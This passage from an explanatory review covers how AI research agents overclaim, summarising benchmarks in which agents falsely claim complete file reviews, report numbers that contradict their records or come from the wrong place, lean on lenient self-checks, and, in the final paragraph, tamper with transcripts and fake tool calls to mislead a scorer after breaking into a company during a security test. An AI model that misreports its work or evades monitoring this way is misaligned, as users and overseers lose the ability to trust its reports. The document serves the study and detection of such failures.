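- **Too wide a scope.** The statement covers cases that the agent didn't test, or that came out differently. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, describes an agent that compared the signals from two kinds of particle at three distances. It claimed that one kind gives the wider signal at every distance, but its own data showed the opposite at two of them.
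- **Causal wording for an association.** In the earlier drug example, the recovery rate was 24 points lower among patients who took the drug. An agent that wrote "the drug lowers recovery by 24 points" would be overclaiming, because doctors gave the drug mostly to severe cases.
- **Too much certainty.** An agent tests 20 people, finds no significant effect and reports that there is none, although such a small test would miss most real effects. Treating a gain from a single random seed as established is a similar mistake.
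- **A false account of the work.** Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, mention an agent that claimed ten random seeds in its paper when it had run nine.

A reader has to compare a claim with the data and the study design to check its scope, causal wording or certainty. They can check the agent's account of its work only if they have a record of what it did.

Overclaiming differs from honest error and from inventing data. Suppose an agent trains a model with nine seeds and its code prints an average accuracy of 81%. If the agent reports that figure without knowing that a bug inflated the scores, it has made an honest error. If it reports 81% "over ten seeds", it has overclaimed. If it had instead made up the 81% without training the model, it would have invented data. Both overclaiming and inventing data misrepresent the work, but most overclaims involve real results.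 An agent can also overclaim without meaning to mislead, for example if it planned ten seeds and lost track of one that crashed.

### Right results with wrong explanations

Eulig gave agents a simulation of a light detector buried in ice. When a muon or an electron passes through the ice, it produces a flash of light, and the simulation records when each photon reaches the detector. The agents had to find out whether these arrival times reveal which particle passed. They could run at most six simulations of 50 events each, with particles passing 10 to 25 metres from the detector.

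One measure that separates the two particles is the share of photons arriving within about a nanosecond of the first. At 10 and 20 metres, this share is about twice as high for muons. The standard deviation of the arrival times is nearly the same for both particles at 10 metres and separates them only at larger distances.

Eulig looked for runs in which the agent's result held up on its own data, but its explanation contradicted those data or its claim went beyond the distances that supported it. He calls this "correct answer, wrong mechanism". Like evidence-grounded accuracy, it separates getting the right answer from having a good reason for it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed five runs with each of four prompts:

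| Prompt | Right result, wrong explanation |
|---|---|
| Open-ended question | 3 of 5 |
| Five required steps, including a challenge to the conclusions | 0 of 5 |
| Working measure supplied | 0 of 5 |
| Background text with a false claim | 1 of 5 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each completed one run per prompt. Three of these eight runs had the problem, including both runs whose prompt required the five steps, so the procedure that seemed to help Claude didn't help Gemini.

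The three Claude agents with the open-ended prompt made the same mistake. They calculated the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's own time range. At 10 metres, this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which separates them well. The agents concluded that light from electrons arrives in a sharper initial burst. But in the same data, the share of photons that arrived in the first nanosecond was 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons, which contradicts that conclusion.

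The measure worked because electron events produced about eight times as many photons. With so many photons, a few usually arrive very late, which stretches the time range so that most of the others fall in its first quarter. The agents reported that the measure gets worse with distance, so they sensibly limited the scope of their claims, but their explanation was still false.

Another agent correctly rejected the false claim in its background text because its data contradicted that claim. But it then recommended the spread of arrival times, arguing that the geometry of a muon's path produces a spread of 10–15 nanoseconds. In its own table, the spread at 10 metres was 6.7 nanoseconds for muons, barely more than the 6.5 for electrons.

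Some of the contradictions are less clear than they look. Gemini 2.5 Flash found a larger spread for muons at 10 and 20 metres but a smaller one at 25. It attributed the reversal to scattered light and still called the spread "a robust indicator". When Eulig pooled many runs, muons did have the larger spread at 25 metres, so the reversal was probably chance. The agent still overclaimed, because it couldn't have known this from its own data.

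Eulig's paper is a position paper that uses these cases to support its argument. They are good evidence that the problem exists in capable agents, and others can check the numbers because the simulation data are public. But they provide little evidence of how often the problem happens. Even if the 20 Claude runs had been alike, 4 cases out of 20 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 44%, and the runs differed considerably because five of the agents received a working measure. Eulig also classified all the runs himself, all of them used one simulation, and the models are no longer among the strongest.

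Eulig also proposes that a reviewer turn the agent's explanation into a prediction for a distance the agent didn't use to support it, then see whether the prediction holds. This check flags four of the seven cases. Catching the other three requires comparing the agent's measure with one already known to work, which isn't possible for a real discovery. Eulig designed both checks after he had classified the cases, so they still need testing on new ones.

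### Claims about work that the agent didn't do

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of agents' false accounts of their own work. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent must review a set of files. Two involve documents (planning a software team's work and vetting mathematical proofs), and three involve code (for example, deciding whether a payment service is ready for release). All the files fit in each model's context window, and the prompt asks the agent to report what its review covered.

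Smyth and colleagues check each report as follows:

1. They record everything that the agent's tools returned to it, including output from subagents (further agents to which it delegated work).
2. A program looks for lines that occur in only one file. If at least one such line reached the agent, the file counts as touched.
3. If the agent left any file untouched, a language model compares its final message and saved report with the list of untouched files. It records whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it, or explicitly claimed a complete review.

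The second step is lenient, since one line is enough. Only 19% of runs read every line, while 32% touched every file. Twelve models completed 1,140 runs between them, with these results in percent:

| Model | Touched every file | If not: admitted it | If not: didn't mention it | If not: claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 17 | 19 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 41 | 0 | 59 |
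| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 25 | 2 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 4 | 40 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 10 | 56 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 5 | 37 | 58 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 24 | 66 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 15 | 30 | 55 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 35 | 13 | 52 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 33 | 8 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 15 | 22 | 63 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 18 | 9 | 74 |
| All | 32 | 20 | 28 | 53 |

Smyth and colleagues call a report on an incomplete review misleading if the agent claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. By this definition, 80% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. Grok 4.6 seldom made an explicit false claim but usually didn't mention the gap, while Claude Opus 5 always either disclosed the gap or claimed the review was complete.

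How often agents claimed a complete review without having read everything depended strongly on the task. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material made this claim about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. More capable models weren't clearly better at disclosing that they hadn't read everything.

In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation to subagents. Agents completed more of the reviews when they had to delegate. Among the incomplete reviews, the share that were misleading rose for the Claude models and stayed close to 100% for the GPT models. The rise may reflect a change in which reviews were left incomplete, rather than delegation making agents less honest. But delegation also adds a source of error, because the main agent can pass on a subagent's claim without checking it.

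The agents' false claims hid missed defects. Each task contained one to four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that touched every file missed 32%. Unread material was probably the cause, since agents reported 83% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 2% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (77%), but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

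OverclaimBench measures whether agents accurately report the work they did, not whether their conclusions are correct. An agent can be right or wrong that a payment service is safe to release whether or not it read every file. The tasks also involve reviewing files rather than statistical analysis. A data-analysis agent could make a similar false claim by reporting a robustness check it never ran, but the benchmark's rates don't show how often that happens.

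The rates may also be higher than in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding tasks partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have put Claude models at a disadvantage. The results don't include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

### Agent-written papers that don't match their records

*MLR-Bench* (2025) asks agents to propose an idea and write a full machine-learning paper. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, it reported invented or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases its researchers inspected. This figure combines the two categories, so the share of cases with invented results could be lower.

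*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark that separates the failures in more detail. Scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, each proposed an unpublished follow-up to one of their own papers and specified the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15 problems without a time limit, and none of their 135 submissions met all the conditions.

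The conditions on integrity ask whether the paper is a faithful account of the work, and 114 of the submissions failed at least one. These were the most common reasons, and one submission can have several:

| Problem | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Paper doesn't match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| Agent claims work that it didn't complete | 68 |
| Agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
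| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 |

Most of these failures were in how agents described their work. Far fewer involved misleading conclusions, although this may partly reflect how the researchers defined the categories. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents passed on none.

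The 114 failures make the papers sound worse than they are, because a paper fails if it misses a single condition. Across all submissions, the agents failed 469 of 2,376 integrity conditions, or about 20%. The number that pass also depends on the judge. The official judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the agents. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges gave OpenAI's agents the lowest failure rates, so the ranking of developers is probably not due to GPT-6 Astra favouring its own work.

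Lee and colleagues also read the full records of 64 submissions and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked for missing runs against the schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. An agent can therefore give a false account because it trusted its own careless check.

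### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues investigated whether unsupported numbers in these papers are invented. They searched the agent's result files for 256 numbers from 18 submissions. After excluding 45 that were settings or extraction errors, they found that 158 of the remaining 211 had the right source and 53 didn't.

In 47 of the 53 cases, the number was in the agent's files but described something other than what the agent claimed. After weighting for how the sample was chosen, such cases made up 81% of the unsupported numbers. In one case, an agent reported a baseline's score as the score of its own method. In another, an agent reported a cost multiplier of 1.57 when the number was a running time of 1.57 seconds. Agents also reported the result from a single seed as an average over several.

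The remaining six numbers weren't in the available files. Some appear to come from earlier literature or from a calculation the agent didn't save, so the agent may not have made them up.

A misattributed number raises less doubt about an agent's honesty than an invented one, but it can mislead a reader just as much. The two errors also need different remedies. An agent could avoid most misattributions by inserting numbers directly from labelled result files. The findings come from one benchmark, and two members of the research team labelled the numbers. A misattributed number doesn't necessarily make the agent's method look better, so the study doesn't show that agents systematically exaggerate.

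### Which expert objections concerned inference?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave a Claude Opus 4.8 agent six days and $3,000 of model use to write a full paper answering each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

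The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Two of the problems concerned inference:

- The conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.
- The agents presented negative results from underpowered tests as substantive findings. They had tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, and then treated the hypotheses as refuted.

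The reviewers also objected to the agents' choice of data and experiments, unclear writing, results of limited interest and heavy reliance on earlier work. Poorly chosen data can lead agents to claim too much, but the choice of data is a problem of research design.

The agents sent their drafts through dozens of rounds of review by AI reviewers, who raised many of the problems that human experts later found. The reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. A caveat can make an overclaim accurate, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence. In this case, the authors found that the conclusions still went too far.

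The study's two papers are too few to estimate how often agents draw unsupported conclusions. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But both verdicts were clear, and another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems.

### Can a reviewer catch an overclaim without the logs?

A knowledgeable reviewer can catch some overclaims from the report alone. If the report gives the sample size, the reviewer can see when a negative result is weak. If it says the treatment was not randomly assigned, the reviewer can question the causal wording. Some of the contradictions Eulig found were in the agents' own tables. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, both human and AI reviewers caught such problems.

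The report alone is much less useful for checking what the agent did. A reader of an OverclaimBench review can't tell which files the agent opened. Readers also can't reliably tell how an agent selected its analysis, and in the immigration study, most analyses by agents with an assigned belief passed review. When an agent reverses its verdict to suit the user, a reader can notice only if the report includes all the estimates.

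Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much the logs add. They studied two systems that write machine-learning papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both tended to select experiments that had done well on the test data. They also sometimes created their own datasets or used only part of the supplied data, without mentioning this in the paper. A language model then tried to detect such flaws:

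| Evidence available | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51% | 0.48 |
| Paper, logs and code | 74% | 0.75 |

With only the paper, the reviewer did about as well as guessing between two answers. Access to the logs and code helped a lot, but it still got about a quarter of the cases wrong. These flaws are in the methods rather than overclaims in themselves, and both systems are now old, but readers have much the same difficulty detecting a false account of the work.

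The reviewer also needs to do more than check that a reported number appears somewhere in the agent's files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this check accepts 87–95% of unsupported numbers, since most of them are real results from the wrong place. They therefore wrote a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on matching results. The program also checks whether slightly different numbers would match equally well, to rule out coincidence.

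The program approved 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those were correct. However, it missed about half of the supported numbers in this sample, so a number it doesn't approve may still be supported. When given the most likely matching results for each number, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 with the wrong source. Using both is probably best. The program can approve the clear cases, and the language model can help a person decide which of the others to examine first.

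A reviewer should rely on logs that separate software recorded while the agent worked, and that the agent had no permission to change. During a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the incident by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Some of the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.
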